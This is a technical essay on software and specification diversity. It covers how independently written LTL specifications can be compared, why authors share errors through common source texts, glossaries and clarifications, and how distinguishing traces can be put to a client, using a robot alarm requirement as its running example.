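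Bishop found negative covariance for some pairs of faults in the re-run of the Project on Diverse Software. A fault in one program could only turn a 0 into a 1, and a fault in the corresponding function of the other could only turn a 1 into a 0, so the two were never wrong together. The equivalent for specifications would be one author who errs only by allowing too much and another who errs only by forbidding too much. The first could be wrong only about traces the client would forbid, and the second only about traces the client would allow. But real authors make both kinds of error, and a usually strict author can still share a misreading with a usually lenient one.

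Littlewood and colleagues consider it "moot" whether negative covariance has any practical use, since nobody could currently justify assuming it for a real system. They expect the covariance to be positive in most cases but smaller than for two authors of the same kind. Experiments are needed to measure how much different languages or backgrounds reduce it.

### What the models assume and what anyone can measure

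Both models assume that the authors are picked independently and at random from their populations. Because θ is defined for a given source text, a misleading sentence in that text makes the situations it affects more difficult but doesn't violate this assumption. A hint that reaches only some pairs of authors does violate it, because their errors are then linked even within a single situation. The models also assume that situations come up at random with fixed probabilities, which fits poorly when an agent searches for profitable loopholes.

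Both models also assume that every situation has a right verdict, although the client may never have decided about some traces. The calculation of 2.5 remaining errors assumes that someone finds every disagreement and that the client settles each one correctly.

An ordinary project can't measure the difficulty function, because measuring θ for one situation would take many separate authors and a project has two or three. Littlewood contrasts this with hardware, where engineers can often observe many copies of a pump in a few kinds of environment. Software has a few versions and an enormous number of inputs, so he regards the software models as largely conceptual.

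Van der Meulen (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, did have enough versions to calculate difficulty functions, using more than 2.5 million programs submitted to an online programming competition. When the programs were unreliable, their failures were close to independent. When they were reliable, a pair failed together about 100 times less often than a single program failed, on average. That is a large gain, but for programs that fail on one input in 10,000, independence would give a factor of 10,000. The pattern fits Knight and Leveson's suggestion that individual slips disappear first and leave the shared faults behind. The competitors were probably mostly students writing short programs, so the factor of 100 is weak evidence about specifications.

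The number of disagreements in a cross-check doesn't determine the number of shared errors. Two authors disagree about a random situation with probability 2(E[θ] − E[θ²]), which doesn't determine the two averages separately. In the example, this gives about seven disagreements per thousand situations. If all thousand situations had the same difficulty, θ = 0.0035, there would also be about seven disagreements, but only 0.012 shared errors on average instead of 2.5. The client would see the same number of disagreements in both cases, although one specification would have about 200 times as many hidden errors.

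A third author helps if someone records how the client settles each disagreement. When difficulty is the same everywhere, the majority is wrong in only a fraction θ of the disagreements, or about one in 300 here. With the ten hard situations, it is wrong in 36 percent of them. So if the client often sides with the lone dissenter, difficulty probably varies a lot, and there are probably other situations in which all three authors made the same mistake. If the client rarely sides with the dissenter, that is much weaker evidence against shared mistakes, because a situation that every author gets wrong (θ = 1) never produces a disagreement for the client to settle.

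## What the authors may share: the source text, the glossary and the answers to questions

An error that every author makes often comes from something that every author received. Some sharing is unavoidable because versions that have to do the same job need a common statement of that job, as Knight and Leveson point out. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, a report for Britain's nuclear operators, say this holds even for safety systems that detect the same danger in different ways. Without a common source, two authors would be specifying different systems, and a disagreement between them would not indicate a mistake. But an error in anything they share can end up in every version, where comparison won't find it.

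### Faults that came from the requirements

The Project on Diverse Software shows how much can depend on the shared text. *PODS* (Bishop, Esp and colleagues, 1986) describes how three teams tested their reactor protection programs separately, then ran them against each other to find the remaining faults. The programmers were experienced and worked under good quality control, and Bishop reports that the comparison found no design faults. Every fault it exposed came from an omission or an ambiguity in the requirements. Five of the faults were in one version only, and two were in two versions.

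Comparing the programs exposed all seven faults because at least one team had avoided each of them. A fault shared by all three programs would have caused no disagreement, and there was at least one. Engineers found it when they later re-ran the project and compared newly corrected programs with the originals, which they had regarded as perfect. The fault came from an incorrect acceptance test, and presumably the teams had adjusted their programs until they passed. Specification writers can inherit an error in the same way if the organizer gives them all the same worked examples and one is wrong.

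In the KFK experiment at Karlsruhe, three teams wrote reactor shutdown programs in three languages from a single specification. Acceptance testing removed only two of the 12 faults that came from the specification, compared with 84 of the other 92, probably because people who write tests from a faulty text expect the faulty behaviour. Bishop also counts ten cases in which two of the three versions had the same fault.

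### Ambiguous, silent and wrong texts

The errors that comparison can find depend on the kind of flaw in the source text. An ambiguous text has more than one reasonable reading. For example, the robot's requirement ends with "until a person resets it", where "it" could be the robot or the alarm. If someone resets the alarm but not the robot, one reading lets the robot move and the other doesn't. If two authors read the sentence differently, comparing their specifications will produce a distinguishing trace, and the client can say which reading was meant.

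Comparing specifications exposes an ambiguity only if the authors read it differently. Suppose the client used "it" to mean the robot, and each author independently takes it to mean the alarm with probability *w*. Two authors disagree with probability 2*w*(1 − *w*), and both are wrong with probability *w*². If *w* is 0.5, they disagree half the time and are both wrong a quarter of the time. If *w* is 0.9, they disagree 18 percent of the time and are both wrong 81 percent of the time. Comparison is therefore much more likely to expose an ambiguity that divides readers than one that nearly everybody misreads in the same way. Ambiguities caused both of the difficult shared faults reported in *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*.

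A silent text doesn't settle what should happen in some situation. The robot's requirement doesn't cover an alarm that is still sounding while someone holds down the reset button. A formula has to allow or forbid movement at that moment anyway. If one author lets the alarm take priority and another lets the button take priority, the comparison exposes the gap. But they may both write

G (alarm implies (still U reset))

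The "until" part is true as soon as the button is down, so this formula lets the robot move while the siren sounds, as long as someone holds the button. Both authors may have intended this, or neither may have thought about it, and their formulas would look the same either way.

A text can also be clear and wrong. Voas and Kassab, in *Simulating Specification Errors and Ambiguities in Systems Employing Design Diversity*, give the example of a specification that defines altitude as the sum of two functions when it should be their difference. Every competent programmer will write a plus sign, so the programs will agree. Comparing the finished versions would not reveal the error, but an author who knows the subject might catch it by asking whether the plus sign is right.

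### The glossary

The authors usually take their shared names for the observable facts from a glossary, which also defines each name. If the glossary defines "moving" as "the wheels are turning", every author's formula requiring the robot to be still will let it swing its arm, however well the author has handled the timing.

An error in the glossary can be harder to discover than one in the source text, because the traces record only the facts the glossary defines. If the glossary defines "still" in a way that ignores the robot's arm, a trace in which the robot is "still" won't show the client that the arm moved. To find the error, the client would have to question the definition.

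Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar dependence in software. A program that manages files and a program that checks the file system for damage do different work, but both rely on the same description of how the data is organized, and the people who write them can misunderstand it in the same way.

A more detailed comparison requires more sharing. If engineers want to compare two programs' internal models of a plant as well as their outputs, they have to specify how the models correspond, which limits how each team can design its program. Littlewood and Strigini think this may do little harm when any sensible design would need the same variables. They consider it far more constraining to give every team the same algorithm in some detail, as some experiments did. By the same reasoning, defining "reset button pressed" in the glossary is fairly harmless, but defining "safe to move" would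 settle most of the author's decisions in advance.

### Answers to the authors' questions

Authors who never meet can still influence one another through their questions to the client or coordinator. In the NASA experiment with twenty programs, the specification's writers were experts in the application and the programmers were not, so the programmers needed many clarifications. At 150 questions per team, the total would have been about 3,000. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the coordinators sent each question and its answer to the programmers of every version, as an amendment to the specification. This risked spreading one programmer's view of the problem to all the others.

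The question can do this even if the answer is right. Suppose an author asks, "While the siren is sounding, may the robot finish a movement it has already started?" and the coordinator correctly answers no. The question implies that the robot must stay still only while the siren sounds, and someone who had read the requirement differently may change their mind. Littlewood and Strigini recommend that the managers decide which answers everyone needs and issue those as formal updates, without revealing the reasoning of the person who asked. Here the update would be "When the alarm starts, the robot must stop at once, even in the middle of a movement."

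Replying only to the author who asked creates differences between the versions. This is a nuisance if the versions have to run together, but in a cross-check it can be useful. Suppose the coordinator's answers are wrong one time in twenty, and an author who gets no answer is wrong about the situation three times in ten. With two authors:

- If the coordinator sends the answer to both, they are both wrong 5 percent of the time, and they never disagree.
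- If only the author who asked gets the answer, both are wrong 0.05 × 0.3 = 1.5 percent of the time, and they disagree 32 percent of the time.

So the private answer reduces hidden errors by 70 percent, but about a third of the time the client has to settle a disagreement that a broadcast would have prevented. This assumes that the second author's mistake is independent of the coordinator's. If both misread the same sentence, a private answer helps less.

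Boeing used different processors for the 777 but not separately written software, because of its experience with such exchanges on an earlier model, the 7J7. Littlewood and Strigini cite Boeing's account, in which the questions and clarifications "irreparably undermined the independence of the three teams". They doubt Boeing's reasoning. The exchanges had presumably improved the requirements, and therefore every version, partly because several teams were examining the same text. Independence was only a means to a reliable system, and they think Boeing might have done better to keep the separate teams. Their argument is at least as strong for cross-checking specifications, where one aim is to find defects in the requirements. An organizer who discouraged questions to protect independence would miss some of those defects.

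A better source text should lead to fewer questions. It may explain part of the drop to 11 questions per team in Lyu and He's later experiment, although the tasks also differed. But the authors also share whatever an organizer adds to make the text clearer.

Corrections to the text also need follow-up. The six-language experiment at UCLA produced 93 faults, of which only two were common faults that came from the specification. Bishop traces these two to illegible text and to a failure to respond to a change in the specification. The organizers then tightened their procedures, and the method came to include checking that every team had acted on each revision.

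### Simulating an error in the source text

Voas and Kassab developed a way to estimate how much damage an error in a shared specification would do. They start with finished programs and a voter, and pick one calculation that the specification requires, such as the altitude. For a given input, the method works like this:

1. Run all the versions normally and record the voter's decision.
2. In one randomly chosen version, change the calculated value at random by up to half, and note the difference. It might be −30.
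3. Add the same difference to the value in every other version. A version that had calculated 500 now continues with 470, and one that had calculated 40 continues with 10.
4. Let the programs finish, and see whether the voter's decision has changed and how many versions now agree on the same altered output.

Adding the same difference to each value keeps any variety that already existed between the versions, while giving them all the same value would destroy it. To simulate an ambiguity, the experimenter changes the value in a randomly chosen group of versions and leaves at least one version unchanged, as if programmers had read the sentence in two different ways.

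Voas and Kassab tried their method for errors, but not the one for ambiguities, on five student programs that control the traffic lights at a junction. Testing 11 calculations on 510 inputs gave 5,610 cases. Before the simulated error was introduced, the programs had a majority decision in 69 percent of the cases. The error changed that decision in 23 percent of those. The calculation for the eastbound red light was the most sensitive, with 164 changed decisions. Voas and Kassab think this was because cars arriving at several sensors at once had confused some of the programmers, but their tests also used that calculation more often than others.

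They call this a toy example. It shows what would happen if people made such errors, not how often they make them. Having separate programmers also doesn't explain why the decision stayed the same in 77 percent of cases, since every version that performed the calculation contained the error. The error just didn't change the majority's output for those inputs.

The idea should be easier to apply to formulas. An organizer can take a sentence in the source text, suppose that it should have said something else, change a draft formula to match and search for traces on which the verdict changes. If "until a person resets it" should have been "until the siren stops", the corrected sentence allows runs that the original forbids, such as those in which the robot stays still while the siren sounds, then drives off after the siren stops but before anyone has reset the robot. The client can then see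 what depends on that sentence and confirm it with particular care. Voas and Kassab wanted results earlier in development but didn't know how to get them, because their method needs finished programs. A draft formula is available much sooner. Omissions are a problem for both methods, because Voas and Kassab say that they cannot easily simulate an incomplete specification, and an organizer cannot change a sentence that is missing from the source text.

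### How far upstream to separate the authors

Littlewood and Strigini advise introducing diversity as early as possible, because even mature organizations have weaker defences against early errors. For specifications, the earliest practical point is usually a conversation with the client, before anyone has written a source text. Two authors who interview the client separately may come away with different requirements, and comparing them can expose an error that both would have taken from a shared text. But this takes more of the client's time and produces more disagreements, some only about emphasis or wording. Keeping several specifications equivalent as they change is also harder and more expensive than maintaining one.

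No experiment has established the best place to separate authors. Some working rules follow from the evidence and the arithmetic:

- If the source is a law or a published standard, give every author the same text, because that text is the requirement. If somebody wrote it for the project, have at least one author talk to the client before seeing it.
- Ask each author for a list of the facts that matter, with definitions, before handing out the common glossary. An author who lists "arm moving" has found the gap in the definition of "moving".
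- Keep worked examples back and use them to test the finished formulas. If the authors need some to get started, give them different ones.
- Write down every question. If the author can carry on without an answer, ask them to choose a reading and record it. Otherwise reply privately.
- If a question shows that the text itself is wrong, send everyone a correction that leaves out the question, and check that each author has applied it.
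- After the comparison, put all the recorded questions to the client again, including those on which the formulas agree. The coordinator who answered them the first time should not be the one who settles them.
- Keep a list of everything that all the authors received, and have someone check each item on it directly, because agreement between the authors is no evidence that those items are right.

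## Making the authors differ on purpose: languages, methods and backgrounds

Keeping authors apart limits what they pick up from the project, but it doesn't change the habits and training they already have. Two engineers who learned the same notation from the same textbooks will probably struggle with many of the same situations. Forced diversity requires the authors to differ, for instance in specification language, method of analysing the requirement or professional background. It aims to give them different difficulty functions, so that the situations one author finds hard are easy for the other. This lowers the covariance in Littlewood and Miller's formula.

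How much a second formal language helps depends on why the hard situations are hard. In the earlier example of a thousand situations, half of all authors get each of ten hard ones wrong, and two authors share 2.5 errors on average. Suppose five of the ten are hard because of a confusing operator in the formal language, and the other five because of a misleading sentence in the source text. If the second author uses another language, with five awkward spots of its own, the pair will share only about 1.25 errors, nearly all of them due to the sentence. But if the sentence accounts for nine of the ten, the pair will still share about 2.25 errors, only slightly fewer than the 2.5 they would share using the same language.

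Littlewood and Strigini group the possible differences by whether they guard against mistakes in the high-level design, the detailed code, or the underlying tools and hardware. They expect a difference at one level to help at the levels below it, but not at those above. Teams that choose different designs will probably also write different code, but teams that use different programming languages may still choose the same flawed design. For a specification, the top level is the author's understanding of what the client wants. Notation belongs to a lower level, so authors who use different notations may still misunderstand the client in the same way.

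### What experiments with languages found

Kelly and Avizienis obtained 18 programs from their specifications in three languages. They reported 21 related faults, according to Knight and Leveson, so using three languages did not eliminate shared faults. One person had written all three specifications, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of using different languages when the specifications also have different authors.

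A later paper also by Kelly, *An Empirical Investigation of the Effect of Formal Specifications on Program Diversity* (McVittie, Yamamoto and Kelly, 1992), examined nine versions of a communication protocol, created using three formal specification languages. It points to evidence that the specification language can have a large effect on the resulting program. But programs that look different can still fail on the same inputs. Also, the programmers in both experiments read specifications in different languages, whereas the authors in a cross-check write them.

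The UCLA flight control study is closer to a cross-check in this respect, because its six teams each wrote in a different programming language. But with only one program per language, the effect of the language could not be separated from that of the team. Bishop counts two similar faults among the six programs, the same number as in Lyu and He's later experiment, where every team used the same language. The comparison shows that a project can have few shared faults without using several languages, but it does not prove that the six languages were useless, because the later project had a more careful process. Across several experiments, Bishop found fewer faults in highly structured languages such as Ada and Modula-2 than in assembler, but the choice of language seemed largely unrelated to how many faults the programs shared.

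Measuring the effect of programming language requires many programs in each language, which the online programming competition provided. Van der Meulen and Revilla (2005), in *The Effectiveness of Choice of Programming Language as a Diversity Seeking Decision*, compared pairs of programs in C, C++ and Pascal for three small mathematical problems. For the largest, 3n+1, they had 5,897 authors using C, 6,097 using C++ and 1,581 using Pascal. They took each author's first submission and removed the least reliable programs from each language's pool until the pools had the same average failure rate. With those rates equal, any advantage of a mixed pair had to come from which inputs its programs failed on.

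When programs failed on more than about 3 percent of inputs, the choice of language made no difference, because failures were close to independent anyway. Among more reliable programs, pairing a C or C++ program with a Pascal one almost always worked better than other pairings, including C with C++. On the 3n+1 problem, the advantage was clearest for failure rates between 0.1 and 1 percent.

Much of the advantage on 3n+1 came from the for loop. To repeat a step for every whole number from *m* to *n*, a Pascal programmer writes "for i := m to n". A C or C++ programmer writes the starting value, the test for continuing and the increase separately, as in "for (i=m; i<=n; i++)", and can get any of them wrong. Programmers made many different mistakes in these loops in C and C++, and almost none in Pascal. C and C++ use the same loop, so pairing them doesn't help with these mistakes. Even so, 38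 percent of Pascal programmers solved 3n+1 at the first attempt, compared with 42 percent of C programmers, so Pascal was not simply the better language.

On another problem, the most reliable mixed pairs did better than independence would predict, because the remaining faulty Pascal programs failed on different inputs from the C and C++ ones. Littlewood and Miller had shown that such negative covariance was possible. But only 71 authors used Pascal for this problem, and at most 20 of their first programs were partly wrong, so the result depends on very few faulty programs.

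Van der Meulen and Revilla thought their evidence was too weak for a definite conclusion. For his thesis, van der Meulen analysed about sixty problems in all and concluded that mixing these three languages adds some reliability, but not much.

One of the most common faults in 3n+1 shows why the gain from using different languages is limited. The problem gives two numbers, *i* and *j*, and asks about all the numbers between them. It doesn't guarantee that *i* is smaller, but at least 26 percent of the authors wrote programs that gave a wrong answer when it was larger. Apart from loop faults, van der Meulen found no significant difference between Pascal and the other two languages in the types of fault people made. If the omission is equally common in every language, two randomly chosen authors will both make it about 7 percent of the time, whichever languages they use.

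Both mistakes have counterparts in specifications. If one author writes U where W was needed, a colleague whose notation lacks that construct cannot make the same mistake, but authors can still forget in any notation that the siren may stop before anyone arrives.

### Different methods and different backgrounds

To catch a case that one author forgot, another author has to look at different cases, and which cases an author looks at depends more on method than on notation. One author might start from the accidents the client fears and work back to their possible causes. Another might follow an ordinary working day step by step. The first might be more likely to ask about the robot's arm, and the second to notice that people silence a siren before they deal with its cause. This is plausible, but it is conjecture.

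The nearest experimental evidence again comes from programs. Popov, Stankovic and Strigini (2012), in *An Empirical Study of the Effectiveness of 'Forcing Diversity'*, used a large population of programs to test rules that make the two programs in a pair differ in particular ways. Some combinations of rules did much better than leaving the differences to chance, but the gains varied a lot between rules and between problems, and more diversity was not always better.

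Littlewood and Strigini had already given reasons to doubt such a rule. Once two teams see a problem differently enough, making them differ further may add nothing, and it may force one of them to use an inferior or unfamiliar technique. They also warn that even if an experiment showed that a particular difference worked in one project, that wouldn't mean it will work in the next.

There is even less evidence on background. Among Knight and Leveson's programmers, 12 held degrees, in subjects including mathematics, physics, astronomy, biology and management science. This variety did not prevent shared mistakes in geometry. But Knight and Leveson did not publish who wrote which program, to protect the programmers' identities, so readers cannot check whether programmers with similar backgrounds shared more faults than those with different ones. Van der Meulen looked briefly at whether programmers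 from different countries made different mistakes, and his impression was that there was little to find. He and a colleague also invited roughly a thousand competitors to take a personality test, but only 40 replied.

None of these studies tested differences in domain knowledge, which probably matter most for specifications. Bishop writes that the near-identical faults in NASA's sensor experiment came largely from misunderstanding the specification or the problem. The programmers had not worked with such sensors, and someone who had might have known that four of the checks can fail together.

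For the robot, a suitable second author might be a supervisor who has worked beside such machines for years. The supervisor probably can't write LTL and may need an engineer to do the formalizing. That engineer must not be the author of the other specification, or one person's misunderstandings could end up in both.

### The alarm requirement in three notations

Suppose that three people separately formalize "Once the alarm sounds, the robot stays still until a person resets it." An engineer writes it in LTL:

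G (alarm implies (still U reset))

A second engineer draws a state machine, a diagram of the conditions a system can be in and the events that move it between them. The diagram has two states, Free and Stopped, and begins in Free. When the siren starts, it changes to Stopped, and when a person presses reset, it changes back to Free. The robot may move only in Free.

The supervisor writes a table of allowed and forbidden runs:

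| Run | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The siren starts, and the robot keeps moving although nobody has pressed reset | Forbidden |
| The siren starts and the robot stops. The siren ends, a person presses reset, and the robot moves | Allowed |
| The siren starts and the robot stops. The siren ends, and the robot moves before anyone presses reset | Forbidden |
| The siren starts and the robot stops. Nobody ever presses reset, and the robot never moves again | Allowed |

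The formula forbids the last of these runs because U requires a reset to happen eventually. The state machine allows it because a simple machine of this kind specifies only what the robot may do at each moment, so it cannot require an eventual reset. If both engineers had written LTL, they might both have chosen U, and nobody would have asked the client whether a person must eventually come.

The engineers also disagree about a run that is not in the table. A person presses and releases reset while the siren is still sounding, and then the robot moves. The state machine allows this because the siren has not started again since the reset. The formula forbids it because it applies whenever the siren is sounding, including after the reset. Either engineer could have written the other's version in their own notation, but LTL lends itself to describing conditions and a state machine to describing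 events, so the change of notation made the disagreement more likely.

Using three notations would not protect the client if all three people misread "once the alarm sounds" as "whenever the alarm is sounding". The first engineer would write G (alarm implies still), the second would have the machine return to Free when the siren ends, and the supervisor would mark the third run "allowed". But the client could still notice the mistake in the supervisor's table, because reading it requires no knowledge of formal languages.

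### The price of a second notation

The supervisor's table covers only four kinds of run, so it can serve only as a set of tests for the other two specifications. The formula and the state machine each cover every run, and a program can search for one on which they differ. Not every pair of notations can be compared automatically like this. When specifications involve numbers of unlimited size or complicated data, there may be no general procedure for deciding whether they mean the same thing. Someone may then have to translate them into a common language first, and a mistake in the translation can create a false disagreement or hide a real one.

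Since diverse specifications might not be equivalent, Bishop expected projects to use a single good method unless someone could prove equivalence. He also found that relatively formal notations reduced faults caused by gaps and ambiguities, so giving one author an informal notation just to make the authors differ would lose some of that benefit. In a cross-check, the risk is that one author gets a situation right but nobody notices that the specifications differ there.

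An author who works in an unfamiliar notation will also make more slips. Most of them will show up as disagreements, which take time to sort out.

The best evidence is therefore for using different languages, which mainly reduces shared slips in particular constructs. Misreadings and forgotten cases are the more dangerous shared errors, and for those an organizer has to rely on differences in method and background, whose benefits are more speculative. With only two authors, it makes sense to look first for different knowledge of the domain and then for different ways of analysing the requirement. A second notation is worth adding if both authors know their own notation well, a program can compare the results, and the notations differ in the constructs that people get wrong. Two temporal logics that both contain U and W would be too similar, like C and C++, because the authors could confuse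 the same operators in either.

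## Comparing two specifications and settling disagreements

A program can compare two LTL formulas completely. It either proves that they allow exactly the same traces or returns a trace that one allows and the other forbids. For two formulas A and B, the procedure is:

1. Make sure that both formulas use the same names for the same facts.
2. Search for a trace that satisfies "A and not B", which is one that A allows and B forbids.
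3. Search for a trace that satisfies "B and not A".
4. If both searches come up empty, the formulas are equivalent. Otherwise, show the client what they found.

Both searches are necessary because one formula may be stricter than the other. If A forbids everything B forbids and more, only the second search will find a trace.

Equivalence is hard to judge by eye. *Testing the equivalence of two formulas*, from the free temporal logic software library Spot, uses the example of (a U b) U a, which means the same as b U a. The longer formula requires a U b to hold at every moment until a becomes true. While a is false, a U b can hold only if b is true at that moment, so b has to hold until a does.

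### Three versions of the alarm requirement

Suppose three authors formalize "Once the alarm sounds, the robot stays still until a person resets it" like this:

- A: G (alarm implies (still U reset))
- B: G (alarm implies (still W reset))
- C: alarm implies (still U reset)

B differs from A by one letter and doesn't require anyone to press reset. C has no G, so it applies only if the siren is sounding at the first step of the trace. Two runs are enough to tell all three apart.

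| Run | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody comes: the siren sounds at the first step and the robot stops. Nobody ever presses reset, and the robot never moves again | Forbids | Allows | Forbids |
| Late alarm: the first step is quiet. The siren sounds at the second, and the robot moves at that step although nobody is pressing reset | Forbids | Forbids | Allows |

No trace satisfies "A and not B", because "still W reset" is true whenever "still U reset" is. The run where nobody comes satisfies "B and not A", so A is stricter than B. A is also stricter than C, because the run with the late alarm satisfies C but not A. B and C each allow a run that the other forbids.

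If the client rejects both runs, only A fits. If the client accepts only the first, B fits, and if the client accepts only the second, C fits. If the client accepts both, all three specifications are wrong.

One trace may not reveal every difference. Suppose only B and C had been written. The client rejects the late alarm, and C's author adds the missing G. This turns C into A, which still differs from B on the run where nobody comes. So the coordinator has to repeat the comparison after every repair until neither search finds a trace.

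### How a program finds the trace

The program first translates formulas into automata. An automaton is a diagram of states connected by arrows, each with a condition on the facts. It reads a trace by following, at each step, an arrow whose condition is true. LTL traces never end, so acceptance can't depend on a final state. The usual solution is a Büchi automaton, which marks certain states as accepting and accepts a trace if it can follow a path that visits accepting states infinitely often.

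To search for "B and not A", the program builds one automaton for B and another for "not A", and combines them into a product that follows both at once. The product accepts a trace only if both automata do. For the alarm formulas, the two automata work as follows:

- The automaton for B has two states, Free and Waiting, and both are accepting. It goes from Free to Waiting when the siren sounds, the robot is still and nobody is pressing reset. It returns to Free when somebody presses reset. If the robot moves without a reset, either in Waiting or at a step when the siren is sounding, there is no arrow to follow and the automaton rejects the trace.
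- The automaton for "not A" looks for an alarm that breaks A. It can pick any step at which the siren sounds and nobody is pressing reset. It then accepts if the robot moves before a reset, or if no reset ever comes.

In the product, the robot can't move before a reset, because the automaton for B would reject the trace. The product therefore accepts a trace only if no reset comes. When the siren sounds and the robot stops, the first automaton enters Waiting and the second enters a state that means "no reset so far". Another step with the robot still and no reset leads back to the same pair of states. This loop can repeat forever, so the program returns a trace with one step of siren followed by "still, no reset" repeated endlessly.

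Such a program returns traces with a finite beginning followed by a cycle that repeats forever, a form often called a lasso. Looking for lassos is enough because the product has a finite number of states. If it accepts any trace, it must have an accepting state that it can reach and then return to. Two LTL formulas that differ on any trace therefore differ on some lasso, which can be written out in full in a few lines.

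*NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to expose several differences in one round. It compares formulas written by language models and picks up to five short traces that together cover as many transitions as possible in an automaton describing the disagreement.

The search can take a very long time, because an automaton can have exponentially more states than its formula has symbols. Deciding whether an LTL formula is satisfiable is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. Every known method takes exponential time on some formulas. This doesn't matter for one requirement about an alarm, but it can for a specification with hundreds of requirements joined by "and". Splitting the search helps. If A consists of the requirements A1, A2 and so on, a trace satisfies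 "B and not A" exactly when it satisfies "B and not A1", or "B and not A2", or one of the others. Each of these searches is smaller, and any trace found also shows which requirement the authors disagree about.

Spot does the whole test with one command, which builds automata for both formulas and both negations and checks whether the two products are empty. Duret-Lutz's *Teaching LTL and ω-Automata with Spot* also describes a web page where anyone can enter two formulas and see traces that distinguish them.

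The software may itself have bugs. Rozier and Vardi, in *LTL Satisfiability Checking*, tested nearly all the public tools then available for translating LTL into automata and found that most were research prototypes. A distinguishing trace is easy to check by evaluating both formulas on it, but an answer of "equivalent" comes with no trace, so it is worth confirming with a second tool.

### Showing the client the trace

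The client should judge the trace and leave the formulas to the people who wrote them. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how students and researchers understand LTL, and found that they made mistakes both reading and writing formulas. A client who has to choose between U and W may pick the wrong one even if they know exactly what the robot should do.

Specialists have trouble with formulas too. Saha and colleagues wanted to check formulas for 106 sections of Virginia's driving laws. The sections averaged 273 words, and comparing them with the formulas was difficult and slow. So for each formula, members of the team looked at one run that it forbade and judged whether the run broke the law. In 89 cases the majority thought it did. This was a fairly weak test, because a single run can show that a formula is wrong but not that it is right. It does show that people can judge runs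 when checking whole formulas would take too long.

The most direct evidence comes from *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, by Prasad, Austen and colleagues. Their tool, PICK, gets several candidate specifications from a language model and asks the user to accept or reject examples on which the candidates differ. It made users more accurate with access-control policies and regular expressions. With linear temporal logic (LTL), it let novices do as well as people with training.

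Somebody still has to describe the trace in ordinary language. For the run where nobody comes, the question might be "The siren sounds and the robot stops. Nobody ever presses reset, so the robot never moves again. Has the robot done anything wrong?" A drawing may work better for longer traces, and Heule and Rozier have built a tool that draws LTL specifications as timelines.

The wording of this question matters because the robot can't make a person press the button. Under formula A, even a robot that behaves perfectly violates its specification whenever the staff forget to press it. The client may well prefer B for the robot, with a separate requirement that somebody on duty attends to every alarm.

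Clients make mistakes as well. In early trials of PICK, a single answer against a candidate eliminated it, and many participants eliminated every candidate. This happened much less often after Prasad and colleagues required two such answers. A coordinator can similarly ask the client about a second trace that exposes the same difference before deciding which author was wrong.

Once the client has answered, the coordinator should record why the authors disagreed, because different causes need different repairs:

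- An author erred. The requirement was clear and one formula doesn't express it, as with C's missing G. The author corrects the formula and looks for the same mistake elsewhere in the specification.
- The requirement was ambiguous. Both authors formalized a reasonable reading, as with U and W. The client chooses one, the coordinator rewrites the sentence, and all the authors check their formulas against the new wording.
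- Both readings are acceptable. One author might let the robot move at the very step when somebody presses reset, while another makes it wait one step longer. If a step lasts a hundredth of a second, the client may not care. The coordinator picks one and notes that the choice was free, so that nobody later mistakes it for something the client needed.

### Why the authors should not vote

Even with three authors, asking the client is safer than going with the majority. On the run where nobody comes, A and C outvote B two to one, but this only shows that two authors wrote U, perhaps after careful thought or because it was the operator they knew best. In the earlier example with ten hard situations, the majority of three authors was wrong in 36 percent of disagreements. And if the sentence is ambiguous, a vote selects the more common reading, and nobody learns that the sentence needs rewriting.

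Voting on each run separately can produce a rule that no author wrote. Consider two runs in which the robot stays still forever and nobody presses reset. If the siren sounds at the first step, A and C forbid the run, so the majority forbids it. If the siren first sounds at the second step, A still forbids the run. But B allows it because B never requires a reset, and C allows it because C ignores later alarms, so the majority allows it. The combined rule, which nobody would want, is that somebody must eventually press reset after an alarm at the first step, but not after a later one. This happens because C's mistake about which alarms count changes the vote on whether a reset is required.

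Saha and colleagues use majority votes, with language models as judges. Their system also stops when all the formulas are equivalent, although they acknowledge that the formulas could all be wrong in the same way. They accept this risk because in their tests the models were much less likely to be wrong together than to be right together. That may be a sensible way to raise the average accuracy of automatic translation, but in a cross-check there is a client who can settle the disagreement.

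### Tools that ask about distinguishing traces

Researchers have built several tools around this kind of question, and their results suggest roughly how many questions a client would face. *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language* (Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar, 2020) presents LtlTalk, which learns commands for a simulated robot that collects coloured objects from dry and wet tiles. The user types a command, such as taking one red item from a certain tile, and demonstrates it once. LtlTalk then generates a few formulas that fit the demonstration. In this example, each formula sets a different requirement for the robot: take one red item, one item of any colour, every red item, or every red item after first crossing a wet tile.

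LtlTalk chooses between them by looking for a short, physically possible trace that satisfies "(A and not B) or (not A and B)". It first shows the robot picking up a green triangle. The user rejects this, which eliminates "any colour". It then shows the robot taking one of two red items without crossing water. The user accepts this, which leaves only the right formula.

Over 50 runs on ten tasks, LtlTalk needed an average of 2.4 questions per run. It found the intended formula in 38 runs, the same 38 in which that formula was among the initial candidates, so the questions did not make up for a missing candidate. One task was to collect an item from each of two places, in either order. Even with a higher limit on formula size, LtlTalk settled on a formula that required a particular order. The intended formula was not among the candidates, and the user's one demonstration was consistent with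 the required order.

Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, reduce this problem by starting from every formula up to a certain size, sometimes as many as 5.1 million. Their program keeps one formula as its guess, shows the user a trace that the guess and a rival classify differently, and discards every formula that conflicts with the user's answer. They tested it on 36 target formulas with a simulated user. When the program compared its guess with all the rivals, it identified every target. It started with ten labelled traces and needed 6.2 more on average, or 2.5 more when limited to traces feasible in a given environment. The simulated user always gave an answer and was always correct, so real clients would probably need more questions.

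A coordinator could borrow this idea to look for shared errors. Once the authors' formulas agree, a program can generate alternatives that none of them wrote and ask the client about the differences. Prasad and colleagues suggest building some candidates from confusions people are known to have. Suppose both authors wrote G (alarm implies still). Comparing their formulas would find nothing. But if the program adds G (alarm implies (still W reset)) as a third candidate, the client will have to say whether the robot may move after the siren stops and before anyone has pressed reset. This works only if the program generates a useful alternative and the glossary contains the facts that alternative needs.

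### What makes exact comparison difficult

Specifications that use different facts need definitions to connect them. In the previous section, the second engineer's state machine reacted to the event of pressing reset, while the LTL formula used a fact that stays true while the button is down. The coordinator can define "pressed" as true at any step where the button is down and was up at the step before. The program then searches for a trace that satisfies both this definition and "A and not B".

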